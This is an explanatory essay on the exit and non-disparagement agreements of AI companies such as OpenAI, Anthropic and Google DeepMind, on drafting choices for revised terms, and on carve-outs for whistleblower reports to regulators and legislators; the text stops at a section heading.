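# Carve-outs and drafting choices in AI companies' revised exit agreements

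## What AI staff sign when they leave, and why the terms were rewritten

An exit agreement, which lawyers also call a separation or severance agreement, is a contract that a company offers to a departing employee, usually exchanging money or other benefits for promises. The employee typically promises not to sue and to keep company information secret, and often not to criticise the company. Such contracts are routine in American business and attract little attention. They matter more to outsiders in artificial intelligence because only a few companies build the most capable systems, and their former employees are among the few people who could describe how they do that work.

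AI companies' exit terms became a public issue on 17 May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the exit papers of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned former staff from criticising it for the rest of their lives. Within a week OpenAI had apologised and announced new terms, and several other AI companies later changed theirs. The companies mostly dropped or narrowed the ban on criticism and added carve-outs, which are written exceptions for certain statements, recipients or subjects. Many AI companies keep their templates private, but OpenAI's old papers leaked, so they show in unusual detail what departing staff received.

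### The papers in the order a leaver meets them

OpenAI (2024) gave people who resigned a packet containing a letter confirming their departure and a contract of about ten pages headed "General Release".

In an ordinary severance deal, the company offers something the employee would not otherwise get, such as a few weeks' salary. Paragraph 1 of OpenAI's contract offered no cash. The only payment was that the employee would keep whatever equity had vested by the last day of work.

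Vested equity means shares or similar units that the employee has already earned. The usual schedule appears in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the founding contract of a company through which staff held their units. Nothing vested in the first year, a quarter vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested monthly over three more years. People normally lose unvested equity just by leaving, without an exit agreement having to take it from them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in 2026 with a public warning about the technology, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested.

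The next part is the general release, the employee's promise to give up legal claims against the company. OpenAI's version covered claims ranging from age discrimination and wages to defamation and whistleblowing. It also covered claims the employee did not yet know about, which California law normally excludes from such a release, so the employee had to waive that protection too. Under a carve-out, the employee could still file charges with a state or federal agency and give it information, but waived in advance any money that resulted. Whistleblowers later challenged that waiver in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. A general release restricts lawsuits but does not, on its own, limit what a person may say in public.

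The confidentiality clause bars former employees from disclosing certain information, whether or not the disclosure is critical of the company. OpenAI defined that information very broadly in paragraph 12, which covered not only trade secrets and computer programs but also policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". A former employee needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any of it.

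Paragraph 14 was a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. The leaver agreed to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Defamation law reaches only false statements, but "disparaging" and "derogatory" have no such limit, so an accurate remark or an opinion could breach the promise. The clause also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, employees and investors, and it had no end date. Its carve-outs covered court orders, legal duties and rights that nobody can sign away, such as the right of workers to act together over their conditions. None covered a person who simply wanted to warn the public about a dangerous product.

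The same paragraph contained a promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors, and readers disagreed about how much this covered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, treated it as a ban on anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that it was only meant to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships with them when they left. Hilton's reading seems more natural for a clause of this kind, but a cautious departing employee with a week to decide could hardly have relied on it.

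Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever", except from a lawyer, an accountant, a tax adviser and close family. If a parent or spouse then talked, the employee was liable. Read literally, the paragraph left open whether a person could admit to having signed something, but this made little difference in practice, because a former employee who explained that she was not free to criticise OpenAI would have disclosed a term. So outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who did not criticise OpenAI was content or silenced by the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counts more than 500 people who may have signed.

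A former employee who broke the secrecy, confidentiality or non-disparagement promises could be liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, face a court order and, if OpenAI won, have to pay its legal fees. OpenAI could also recover "any payments" made under the agreement, which the contract defined to include equity. Equity was the only payment, so someone who signed to keep it could still lose it years later over a critical remark. Most disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco, with each side paying half the cost.

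### What people promise on joining, and what on leaving

An engineer who agreed to keep model designs secret when she joined an AI company must still do so after she leaves, whether or not she signs the exit papers. New staff at OpenAI signed a Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement when they started, and the exit contract restated those duties without replacing them. A promise never to disparage the company, if first presented in an employee's final week, is a new obligation that the employee can in principle refuse.

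Criticising a company is also different from disclosing its confidential information. If a former researcher writes, based entirely on press reports, that a company releases its products too quickly, a non-disparagement clause covers the remark even though it discloses nothing. If he instead praises his old team by mentioning the excellent test score of an unreleased model, a confidentiality clause covers the remark even though it criticises nobody.

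Many of the most important criticisms fall under both the confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to lead research at METR, a body that evaluates AI models, argued in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that confidentiality holds back more criticism than non-disparagement does. She reasoned that the confidentiality agreement already bars any criticism based on what a person saw at work, so the non-disparagement clause adds only criticism based on public information. This is a little too strong, since a person can state an opinion ("I no longer trust the leadership") without revealing anything confidential. But it is a useful warning for anyone who judges a revised agreement only by whether it contains a non-disparagement clause, because a company can delete that clause and still prevent most of the same criticism.

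### Seven days to sign, and the equity behind the deadline

The pressure to sign came from the combined terms of two documents. Under section 7.5 of the 2023 holding-company agreement, a departing member who did not sign a general release within 60 days would have their units "cancelled and reduced to zero". The resignation letter repeated this condition in one plain sentence. The exit contract had a much shorter deadline and became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days.

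The 2023 agreement required only a release of claims. Anyone who read it on joining would have expected to give up the right to sue, and might have thought that fair. But the "General Release" they were given on leaving also contained the lifelong non-disparagement clause and the secrecy clause. A departing employee could perhaps have argued that a release of claims alone would satisfy section 7.5, but they would have needed a lawyer's help and had little time to find one.

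According to emails obtained by Vox, when one departing employee asked OpenAI for another week to review the papers, the company replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative answered that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and said this was true for everyone. Vox reported that most people signed. When one man refused the first version and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its approach and told him he would be excluded from future tender offers unless he signed.

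The second threat, exclusion from tender offers, mattered because OpenAI was a private company and its staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for holders to sell. A person barred from every tender offer still owns the units but may never be able to sell them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) identifies this as a source of leverage across the leading AI companies, because equity makes up a large share of pay and the employer controls how staff can cash it in.

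Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows how much refusing to sign could cost. He joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in April 2024 and would not sign the exit agreement. In a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished, he valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million; TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put it at about $2 million, and Sayidali and colleagues at nearly $2 million. The estimates may differ because units that trade only occasionally have no firm price. Perhaps more telling is the equity's share of his family's net worth, which Kokotajlo estimated at 85% or more in a LessWrong thread that simeon_c had started in the hope of compensating him. When another reader asked what he meant, he confirmed that the family had $15 left for every $85 given up.

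"I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", he wrote in the same thread, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He also pointed out that he was still not completely free to speak, because of the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. He was prepared to give up something like $2 million to be able to voice opinions but still not share inside information, so it is not surprising that few colleagues made the same choice.

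Barnes recalled that when she signed, it never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. She had assumed that the non-disparagement clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, because a ban on such criticism seemed absurd. Legal advice she received later suggested that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

### OpenAI's explanation

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X the day after Piper's report. Davies, in *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*, quotes him as calling it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Altman accepted that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity, and said he had not known about it but should have. He also said OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so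 if people declined to sign. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

Vox then published the documents, and the signatures were hard to reconcile with this account. Altman had signed the holding company's papers in April 2023. Kwon's name was on the resignation letter, and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap's name was on the release. Altman may well have been telling the truth about what he knew, since an executive can sign a long company agreement without taking in section 7.5. Ignorance of the condition in the letter is harder to believe, because it is a single sentence of ordinary English.

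None of the leaked papers contradict the statement that OpenAI never cancelled vested equity. The statement covered even people who had not signed, so on the company's account Kokotajlo's units were safe, but he could not have known that when he made his decision. Zero cancellations is also what one would expect if nearly everybody signed, because the company would then have had little occasion to carry out the threat. The statement did not settle whether former employees could still sell in tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that they had historically been eligible to sell at the same price and that the company did not expect this to change, but did not promise that it wouldn't.

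On 22 May OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would also release former staff from existing clauses, except mutual ones, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported on the memo OpenAI sent to former employees the next day.

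### What was unusual about it

Much of the wording was standard. The severance templates that law firms and investors give American start-ups commonly include a non-disparagement clause and a clause that keeps the agreement's terms secret. One typical law-firm version bars disparaging or derogatory statements to the press, industry groups, customers and current or former employees, and it also sets no end date.

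Companies have ordinary reasons for wanting these terms. Managers often cannot publicly explain a dismissal, because doing so may expose the company to a lawsuit or reveal something about a colleague, so an angry former employee can give their side unanswered. Keeping the terms secret stops the next person who leaves from demanding the same money.

Departing OpenAI staff had more to lose by refusing to sign than people offered severance usually do. Someone who turns down a standard offer loses a payment they had not yet earned, often a few weeks' or months' salary, and keeps everything they already had, whereas OpenAI's staff risked pay they had been earning for years. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". OpenAI also had less reason than usual to keep the terms secret. The contract listed only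 the units each person already held, with no individually bargained sum to hide, so the secrecy clause mainly hid the restrictions.

### What a drafter has to decide

A company rewriting its exit agreement has to decide whether to restrict criticism at all. The confidentiality clause already covers most of what staff learned at work, so a non-disparagement clause mainly prevents criticism based on opinions and public facts, and the company should be able to explain why that is worth paying for. If the clause stays, it needs an end date. Without one, a researcher who leaves OpenAI at thirty could be barred from criticizing it for fifty years. A limit of a year or two would cover the period when a bitter departure is likely to do the most damage.

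The exceptions are harder to draft. OpenAI's old contract already had an exception for speaking to government agencies, but it didn't cover speaking to the public. Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind sought that freedom in their "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. If an exception applies only to the non-disparagement clause, the confidentiality clause can still prohibit disclosure of the same facts.

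A new template also doesn't change the terms for people who signed an earlier version. Paragraph 19 of OpenAI's contract allowed changes only through a document signed by both sides. The company therefore has to find these people and either tell them it does not intend to enforce the old clause or actually end their obligation.

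## Choosing to drop, limit or share the ban on criticism

A company rewriting its exit agreement has roughly five choices about the non-disparagement clause. It can leave the clause out, or use it only when settling individual disputes. It can make the clause mutual, so that the company also promises not to criticise the departing employee. It can end the clause on a set date or on the last day of the job, or narrow it to certain subjects or to false statements. The company can also combine these options, and probably should if it needs a clause at all.

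An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Ruth tests AI models for safety at a company with 900 employees. The company dismisses her on 1 March 2027 after she falls out with her manager, and offers her $60,000 in severance for a general release. It plans to launch its next model on 1 September 2027. (Ruth, the company, the sums and the dates are all made up.) On 2 March she would like to say four things in public, and she honestly believes all of them:

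- The company's published safety report covers fewer tests than last year's did.
- She does not trust the leadership to delay a launch.
- Her manager cut the testing of the next model from six weeks to two.
- Her manager shouted at people in meetings.

The table shows which of these she may say that day under each version of the agreement, assuming an ordinary confidentiality clause.

| Version of the agreement | Fewer published tests | Distrust of leadership | Shortened testing | Shouting manager |
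|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clause only in individual settlements | Yes, unless she settles | Yes, unless she settles | No | Yes, unless she settles |
| Mutual clause | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Clause for one year | Wait until March 2028 | Wait until March 2028 | No | Wait until March 2028 |
| Clause ending with the job | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clause on her dismissal and colleagues' conduct | Yes | Probably | No | No |
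| Clause on false statements | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if she can prove it |

Ruth knows about the shortened testing only from her work, so the confidentiality clause covers it in every version and the answer stays the same.

### Leaving the clause out

Without the clause, Ruth gets $60,000 for giving up her legal claims and can say the other three things. The company also benefits, because outsiders have less reason to wonder whether it paid for a former employee's praise.

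The weak point is the confidentiality clause. OpenAI's old definition of confidential information included "practices", which, read literally, would cover a manager's habit of shouting in meetings. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* has a narrower definition, which excludes information that is or becomes public through no fault of the contractor and information the contractor gets from someone who was free to share it. Those terms are for contractors, so they don't show what Anthropic's employees sign, but any company could copy the exclusions. Without them, Ruth might hesitate to discuss even the published safety report, since her reading of it draws on what she learned at work.

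A company that drops its ban on criticism still has a strong way to punish disclosure, because it can dismiss staff for breaking confidentiality rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. More than two years earlier, OpenAI had said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. The researchers were current staff, and it is not known exactly what they shared, so the case is weak evidence of whether OpenAI treated them fairly.

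Labs can pressure critics in ways that no version of the exit agreement would prevent. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Beth Barnes listed examples, including losing interest in joint research with a critic and treating the critic's former colleagues worse.

### Keeping it for individual settlements

Suppose Ruth threatens to sue over her dismissal. Under this option the standard $60,000 still comes with no ban on criticism, but the company can offer her another $40,000 for a settlement that includes one. She may well want to accept, because she gets more money, avoids a long legal fight and may not want to discuss her dismissal in public anyway. The company ends the dispute quietly, and everyone else who leaves stays free to criticize it.

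This works only if the two offers are separate. If Ruth loses the original $60,000 by refusing the clause, the company has only renamed its standard clause. It could also call every departure "negotiated" on the grounds that each leaver had a chance to suggest changes. The company can prevent this by offering a separate payment for the ban, which a leaver can turn down without losing anything else.

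Pricing the non-disparagement clause separately might also make people think harder about what they are giving up. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, the researcher Neel Nanda described leaving Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. He had far better conditions than people leaving OpenAI did. He received a cash payment and had no equity at stake, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated changes to other parts of the agreement. Yet Nanda did not push back on the non-disparagement clause. He later wrote that he had "undervalued my ability to speak freely" and had not seriously considered leaving without signing.

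A harder problem is that people with disputes often have the most to say. A researcher whose company pushes her out for objecting to a launch has both an employment claim and a warning to give. Under a broad settlement, the company pays her to stay silent about both. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens if the settlements are secret, but a company could at least publish how many settlements it signs each year that ban criticism.

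### Making the promise mutual

Mutual clauses sound fair, and advisers often recommend them. In Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren't gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs*, Amy Spurling, who has worked in human resources for more than two decades, suggests that departing employees ask for a mutual clause if the draft binds only them.

Ruth has good reason to want a mutual clause. Only a few companies do her kind of work, and the next one may well ask her old manager about her. Defamation law would help her only against false statements of fact, and a general release can take away part of that protection. Under OpenAI's old release, for example, leavers gave up defamation claims over anything that happened before they signed. A mutual clause could also stop the company from making remarks that are true or are opinions, such as "she was difficult to work with".

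When the ban on criticism is shared, a departing employee's protection depends on whom the clause binds. If it binds only the company, it covers press releases and probably anything the company tells an employee to say. It does not clearly cover her manager privately criticizing her to a friend at another lab, because the manager never signed it.

A stronger version names the people whose opinion matters, such as the chief executive and Ruth's manager. They can sign personally, which lets Ruth bring a claim against them directly, or the company can promise that they won't disparage her and agree to pay her if they do. A common compromise is for the company to promise only to *instruct* the named people not to disparage her. This is weaker because a single email fulfils the promise, even if they disparage her afterwards.

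The company can't realistically bind all 900 employees. It can't monitor their conversations, and it couldn't instruct them without telling them about an agreement that both sides have probably promised to keep secret. The employees would also face a new ban on criticism and get nothing in return.

The clause Nanda signed shows how lopsided mutual wording can be. Nanda and Anthropic each agreed not to make any "disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, or to get anyone else to make one. The promise also protected the other side's directors, officers and employees, which helped only Anthropic because Nanda is an individual. He therefore promised not to disparage anyone at Anthropic, but its employees made no promise about him. The ban on using other people does help Nanda a little, since it should cover Anthropic getting someone else to brief a journalist against him.

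The phrase "disparaging or untrue" also means that a true remark could break the promise. Both sides could still make whistleblowing reports under UK employment law and report crimes or regulatory breaches to the authorities, but the text Nanda posted has no exception for public criticism and no end date. Another clause required both sides to keep secret the agreement's existence and the circumstances that led to his departure.

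Remedies can be just as uneven. OpenAI's old contract was not mutual, but its penalties show what happens if a company adds its own promise not to criticise to a standard draft and changes nothing else. If Ruth criticises the company, it can demand its $60,000 back, plus damages and legal fees. If the company criticises Ruth, she has no payment to demand back. She also has to find out about the remark, which is difficult if it was private, and then show that the company was responsible and that the remark caused her a loss. The loss is hard to prove because employers rarely tell candidates that they turned them down over a phone call.

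A drafter can fix some of this by setting a sum that the company owes Ruth for each breach, as long as it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, because courts may refuse to enforce a penalty. The agreement can also say that her promise ends if the company breaks its own. Ordinary contract law may already free her after a serious breach, but if she relied on that, she would risk $60,000 on an arbitrator agreeing that the breach was serious.

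Even a well-drafted mutual clause usually restricts the company less than the leaver. Few companies want to attack a former engineer in public, and many already have a policy of confirming only job titles and dates to a new employer. But Ruth gives up the right to criticise one of the few companies she knows well.

A mutual clause is a fairer trade for a co-founder or a famous researcher, whom the company might want to criticise. These seem to be the people who had mutual clauses at OpenAI. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Jacob Hilton guessed that they were the group who left to found Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. Kelsey Piper wrote there that the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever was one of them. If so, the clauses remained in force for some of the best-informed potential critics, because OpenAI left mutual clauses out when it released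 other former staff. OpenAI could have released these people too, since a company can give up its rights under a mutual clause and still keep its own promise not to criticise.

### Putting an end date on it

If Ruth's clause lasts a year, she can speak on 1 March 2028, six months after the model goes on sale. Her distrust of the leadership and her point about the published tests would have been most useful before the launch, when the company could still have changed its plans. A limit that suits angry remarks about a dismissal is probably too long for remarks about a product, because the company may have replaced the product before the limit expires.

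The starting date matters almost as much as the length. Many contracts count from the "termination date", which can fall well after a person's last day at work. If Ruth stops work on 1 March 2027 but stays on the payroll for three months' notice, a one-year clause runs until June 2028. If the period starts with her final severance payment, it could end later still. The simplest solution is to write the end date into the contract.

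The other restrictions continue after the ban on criticism ends. OpenAI's old contract required leavers to protect confidential information "at all times", and an agreement with that wording would still stop Ruth from discussing the shortened testing, even in 2048. If she also promised to keep the terms secret forever, she could criticise the company in March 2028 but couldn't explain that a contract had kept her quiet for a year. People would reasonably wonder why she had waited. Any promise to keep the ban secret should therefore end no later than the ban does.

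None of the clauses documented at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has an end date after departure, so they can't serve as models for a time limit. Companies do write time limits into other agreements. A former OpenAI employee commenting on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* mentioned a "time-bounded" non-solicitation agreement with Alphabet, Google's parent company. Such agreements usually restrict recruiting former colleagues or approaching clients.

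According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google recently changed its hiring contracts for new staff so that the ban on criticism ends when they leave the company. Google still controls what current staff say about it in public, which most employers would consider normal. But a researcher who wants to warn the public has to quit first and so loses access to whatever worried her. An exit agreement could also bring the ban back, so anyone relying on the change would need to read both documents.

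### Limiting it to false statements or certain subjects

A ban on false statements lets Ruth say anything true, but she could have trouble proving it. OpenAI's old contract required departing employees to hand back every company document, and a similar term would leave Ruth's evidence about her manager in her former employer's files. She might also make a small mistake, such as saying the safety report left out eleven tests when it left out ten. A fair version would require the company to prove a statement false and would exempt opinions and good-faith mistakes. The clause would then add little to defamation law, except that the company could bring its claim in private arbitration and perhaps recover the severance.

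Limiting the clause by subject is more promising. Ruth could promise not to discuss her dismissal or her colleagues' personal conduct, but remain free to discuss the company's products, safety work and public statements. The company would still avoid a public fight about her manager's temper.

Subjects can overlap. If Ruth thinks the company dismissed her for objecting to the shorter testing, her dismissal is also a safety issue. The agreement should specify which rule applies, and it would be sensible to allow a statement that concerns both subjects, subject to the confidentiality clause. It should also make clear that "colleagues' personal conduct" does not include the decisions of senior executives. Otherwise, even saying "I don't trust the leadership" could be a breach.

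A company could instead keep a general ban and add an exception for safety warnings. That is worse for Ruth, because she would have to show that each remark fits the exception, whereas under a narrow ban the company would have to show that the remark is covered.

### How much of this does the company need?

Defamation law already lets a company sue over damaging false statements, and confidentiality terms already protect its secrets. But an employer could fairly argue that a defamation suit is slow and public, and may spread the accusation further. In California, a judge can also throw out a weak defamation claim about a public issue early and make the company pay the critic's legal costs. These drawbacks make a contract claim in private arbitration much more attractive to the company.

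But companies rarely bring the contract claim either. Omar Ochoa, a Texas lawyer who represents employees, told Fortune that monitoring former staff and suing them often costs too much, so the clause works mainly as a deterrent. Companies are more likely to enforce it against executives. The clause deters the wrong people, because a careful person with a fair criticism is more likely to keep quiet than someone angry enough to ignore the contract.

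The best argument for a clause is still that a company can't explain some dismissals in public. Ruth can say publicly that her manager shouted at people, and the company can't reply that six colleagues had complained about her. Her remark may well be true, so neither defamation nor confidentiality law helps much. A narrow clause is a reasonable answer to this problem.

The argument does not apply to criticism of the company's products or judgement, because the company can respond. If Ruth says the safety report covers fewer tests, the company can explain why or publish more results, and it has a press office, which she lacks. Some leavers will present a personal grudge as a safety concern, but the company can respond to that too, and readers can judge for themselves.

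A company can meet most of its legitimate needs with no ban on criticism in its standard papers and a narrow one in individual settlements. Ruth would get $60,000 for the general release and could take another $40,000 for a mutual promise, lasting until 1 March 2028, about her dismissal and the people involved. She could still discuss the published report and the leadership on 2 March 2027. If the company thinks $40,000 is too much for such a limited promise, it could offer less.

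### Current terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Since May 2024, OpenAI's stated default has been to have no clause banning criticism. The statement it gave CNBC, which NBC Los Angeles carried, covered only "standard departure paperwork", which leaves room for a clause in an individual settlement. The statement also described the new papers but did not reproduce them, and it is now two and a half years old, so anyone leaving OpenAI would need to check their own documents.

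Anthropic made a similar change. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June 2024. He added that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity. He called the past "routine use" of these terms a mistake, which does not rule out using them in particular cases. Anthropic also said it would continue to honour mutual agreements. Jacob Coxon's public warning on resigning is consistent with the new default, though he may never have had a severance agreement to sign.

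At Google DeepMind the ban is in the employment contract. Some London staff agreed never to criticise Google, even after leaving, according to a Washington Post investigation described in International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The Post had reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees. Many signed as a condition of getting the job, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), so refusing would have meant turning down the job rather than severance pay.

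New hires can now criticise Google after they leave, but International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that existing contracts had not changed. Two researchers on the same team could therefore have different rights depending on when they joined. Google says it does not enforce the older clause against former staff. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* says Google has begun removing the clause from new contracts, but calls it an NDA, the usual name for a confidentiality agreement. A new hire who took that literally could get into serious trouble, because the change Google described does not allow anyone to share confidential information.

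These three companies' terms don't show what Meta, xAI, Microsoft or a newer laboratory asks of its staff. A job candidate at any of them can ask to see the standard exit agreement before accepting the job, when she has the least to lose by refusing the agreement.

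## Writing the exception for reports to regulators and legislators

The confidentiality clause stops Ruth from telling the public that her manager cut the next model's testing from six weeks to two. A carve-out for reports to government can let her tell an official. Such carve-outs are common in American exit agreements, but some fail because of a word or two. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has penalised companies whose carve-outs look fine on a quick reading.

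The drafter must settle seven things: who may receive a report, what it may be about, how sure the former employee must be, which of her promises the exception overrides, whether she must get the company's permission or notify it, whether she can hand over documents, and whether she can keep a reward. A mistake in one can undo the other six. For example, if she may report anything to any official, but only with the legal department's approval, she is hardly better off than with no exception.

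### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* described a letter of 1 July 2024 to the SEC's chair on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" OpenAI whistleblowers, who had recently filed a formal complaint. They objected that the non-disparagement clause had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected to the agreements' secrecy and to a term that made staff give up whistleblower awards. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), they wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

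The complaint seems fair even though OpenAI's old exit contract had an exception for agencies. A former employee who read that exception alongside the consent requirement and the waiver of awards could reasonably have been unsure whether she could tell the SEC anything important.

A spokesperson told the Washington Post that OpenAI's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Neither point addresses the awards. A policy for employees also does little to help someone who has left under a contract with different terms.

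On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had received the whistleblowers' letter, asked Sam Altman for the revised agreements and a list of SEC investigations since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). He also asked for every request staff had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. This was a good question, because a company that requires permission should have a record of such requests. A low number would still be hard to interpret, since staff might not have needed permission or might not have dared to ask.

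OpenAI does not seem to have published an answer, and the SEC does not seem to have announced any action against it over the agreements. This doesn't show that the agreements were lawful, because the SEC often closes investigations without announcing it. An order now looks fairly unlikely. The law firm Debevoise wrote in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that the SEC under the current administration has put less emphasis on such cases. The firm still advised companies to check their severance agreements, because a later administration may take a different view.

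### Three rules that shape the wording

The complaint rested on SEC Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011. The rule, titled *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for some information about legal advice. The rule doesn't provide model contract language, so companies have to work out for themselves whether their contracts would deter someone from contacting the SEC.

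The rule applies to private companies, including AI companies. But it protects only contact with the SEC about securities law. Ruth could rely on it if her company had told investors that it tests every model for six weeks, since that statement might have misled people who bought its shares. If the company never mentioned testing to investors, she would need some other protection.

Federal law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) protects a person from trade-secret liability for giving a secret to a government official or a lawyer, if she does it in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same immunity covers sealed court filings. Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract with staff about confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy that does. A company that leaves the notice out can still sue the employee, but it can't recover extra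 damages or legal fees from her under the federal statute.

This notice is only a partial exception. The immunity covers claims under trade-secret law, so it does not clearly stop a company from suing for breach of contract. "Solely" and "in confidence" are also strict conditions. If a drafter copies them into the main carve-out, the company could argue that Ruth lost her protection because she also wanted to get back at her manager.

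California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, requires its own statement in exit agreements that restrict what people can disclose about workplace conditions. Under section 12964.5 of the state's Government Code, the agreement must state that nothing in it prevents them from "discussing or disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace". The statement must extend to any conduct that the employee has reason to believe is unlawful. It doesn't limit who can receive the information, so it covers a conversation with a colleague or a journalist as well as one with an official. But selling an under-tested model to the public may be lawful, and may not count as an act "in the workplace".

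The same section gives a departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's old seven-day deadline would usually have only just met this requirement.

### Asking permission, giving notice and speaking first

The SEC brought its first case over a restrictive confidentiality agreement against KBR, a Houston company that made witnesses in its internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement. According to *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), the SEC's order, witnesses could not discuss the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department", and could lose their jobs if they did. The SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had stopped from coming forward, but KBR still paid $130,000. KBR and the other companies discussed below settled without admitting or denying the findings, so these orders show how the SEC reads a contract but not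 whether a court would agree.

KBR's replacement wording is useful to drafters because it freed staff from needing authorization to report and from having to notify the company that they had reported. Removing only the approval requirement would have left most of the problem in place. If a former employee has to tell the company before she calls the SEC, she can't report anonymously, and her former manager has time to prepare a response before any investigator asks a question.

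J.P. Morgan Securities, the bank's brokerage arm, used a carve-out with a less obvious defect. From 2020 to 2023 it asked clients who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to sign a confidential release, and at least 362 did. The release allowed "responding to any inquiry" from the SEC but did not let clients contact the SEC themselves. The SEC (2024) found that this barred voluntary reports, and the company paid $18 million. J.P. Morgan's own reports of some of the disputes to the brokerage industry's regulator did not change the outcome.

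The signers were clients, but the same words would be just as damaging in an exit agreement. An agency can only inquire into something it has heard about. If Ruth is the only person outside the company who knows about the shortened testing, no agency will send her the inquiry she is free to answer. Carve-outs for disclosures "required by law" have the same problem, because they cover a response to a subpoena but not a voluntary phone call with a regulator.

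### Who may receive the report

These exceptions often call the recipient an "agency", which leaves out people to whom an AI researcher may need to report. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed three federal bodies, including the SEC, and any other agency "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations". Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but does not enforce laws, so a researcher in London could not be sure that it counted. Congress doesn't count on a natural reading, because it makes laws but does not enforce them.

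Leaving legislators out of the exception matters most when what staff want to report is dangerous but legal. Suppose no law or regulation governs how long Ruth's company must test its model. A regulator who hears about the two weeks may be alarmed but has no rule to enforce. A legislator can hold a hearing, write to the chief executive or propose the missing rule. An exception that covers only regulators would, oddly, let staff report the danger only to officials who cannot act on it.

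Naming "Congress", as KBR's replacement wording did in 2015, is a good start. A careful drafter would add committees and staff, because most people who contact a senator's office will speak to a staffer first. The list should also include state legislators, since California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. For employees abroad, the clause should also cover their national parliament.

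The company can fairly object that SEC staff work under confidentiality rules, whereas a member of Congress can read a document aloud on the House floor, and the Constitution protects the member from any lawsuit over it. Leaked source code or security details could do real damage. The agreement should probably restrict a few kinds of documents and leave Ruth free to describe the problem in her own words. A competitor would learn very little from hearing that her company had cut a testing period from six weeks to two.

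### What it may be about, and how sure she must be

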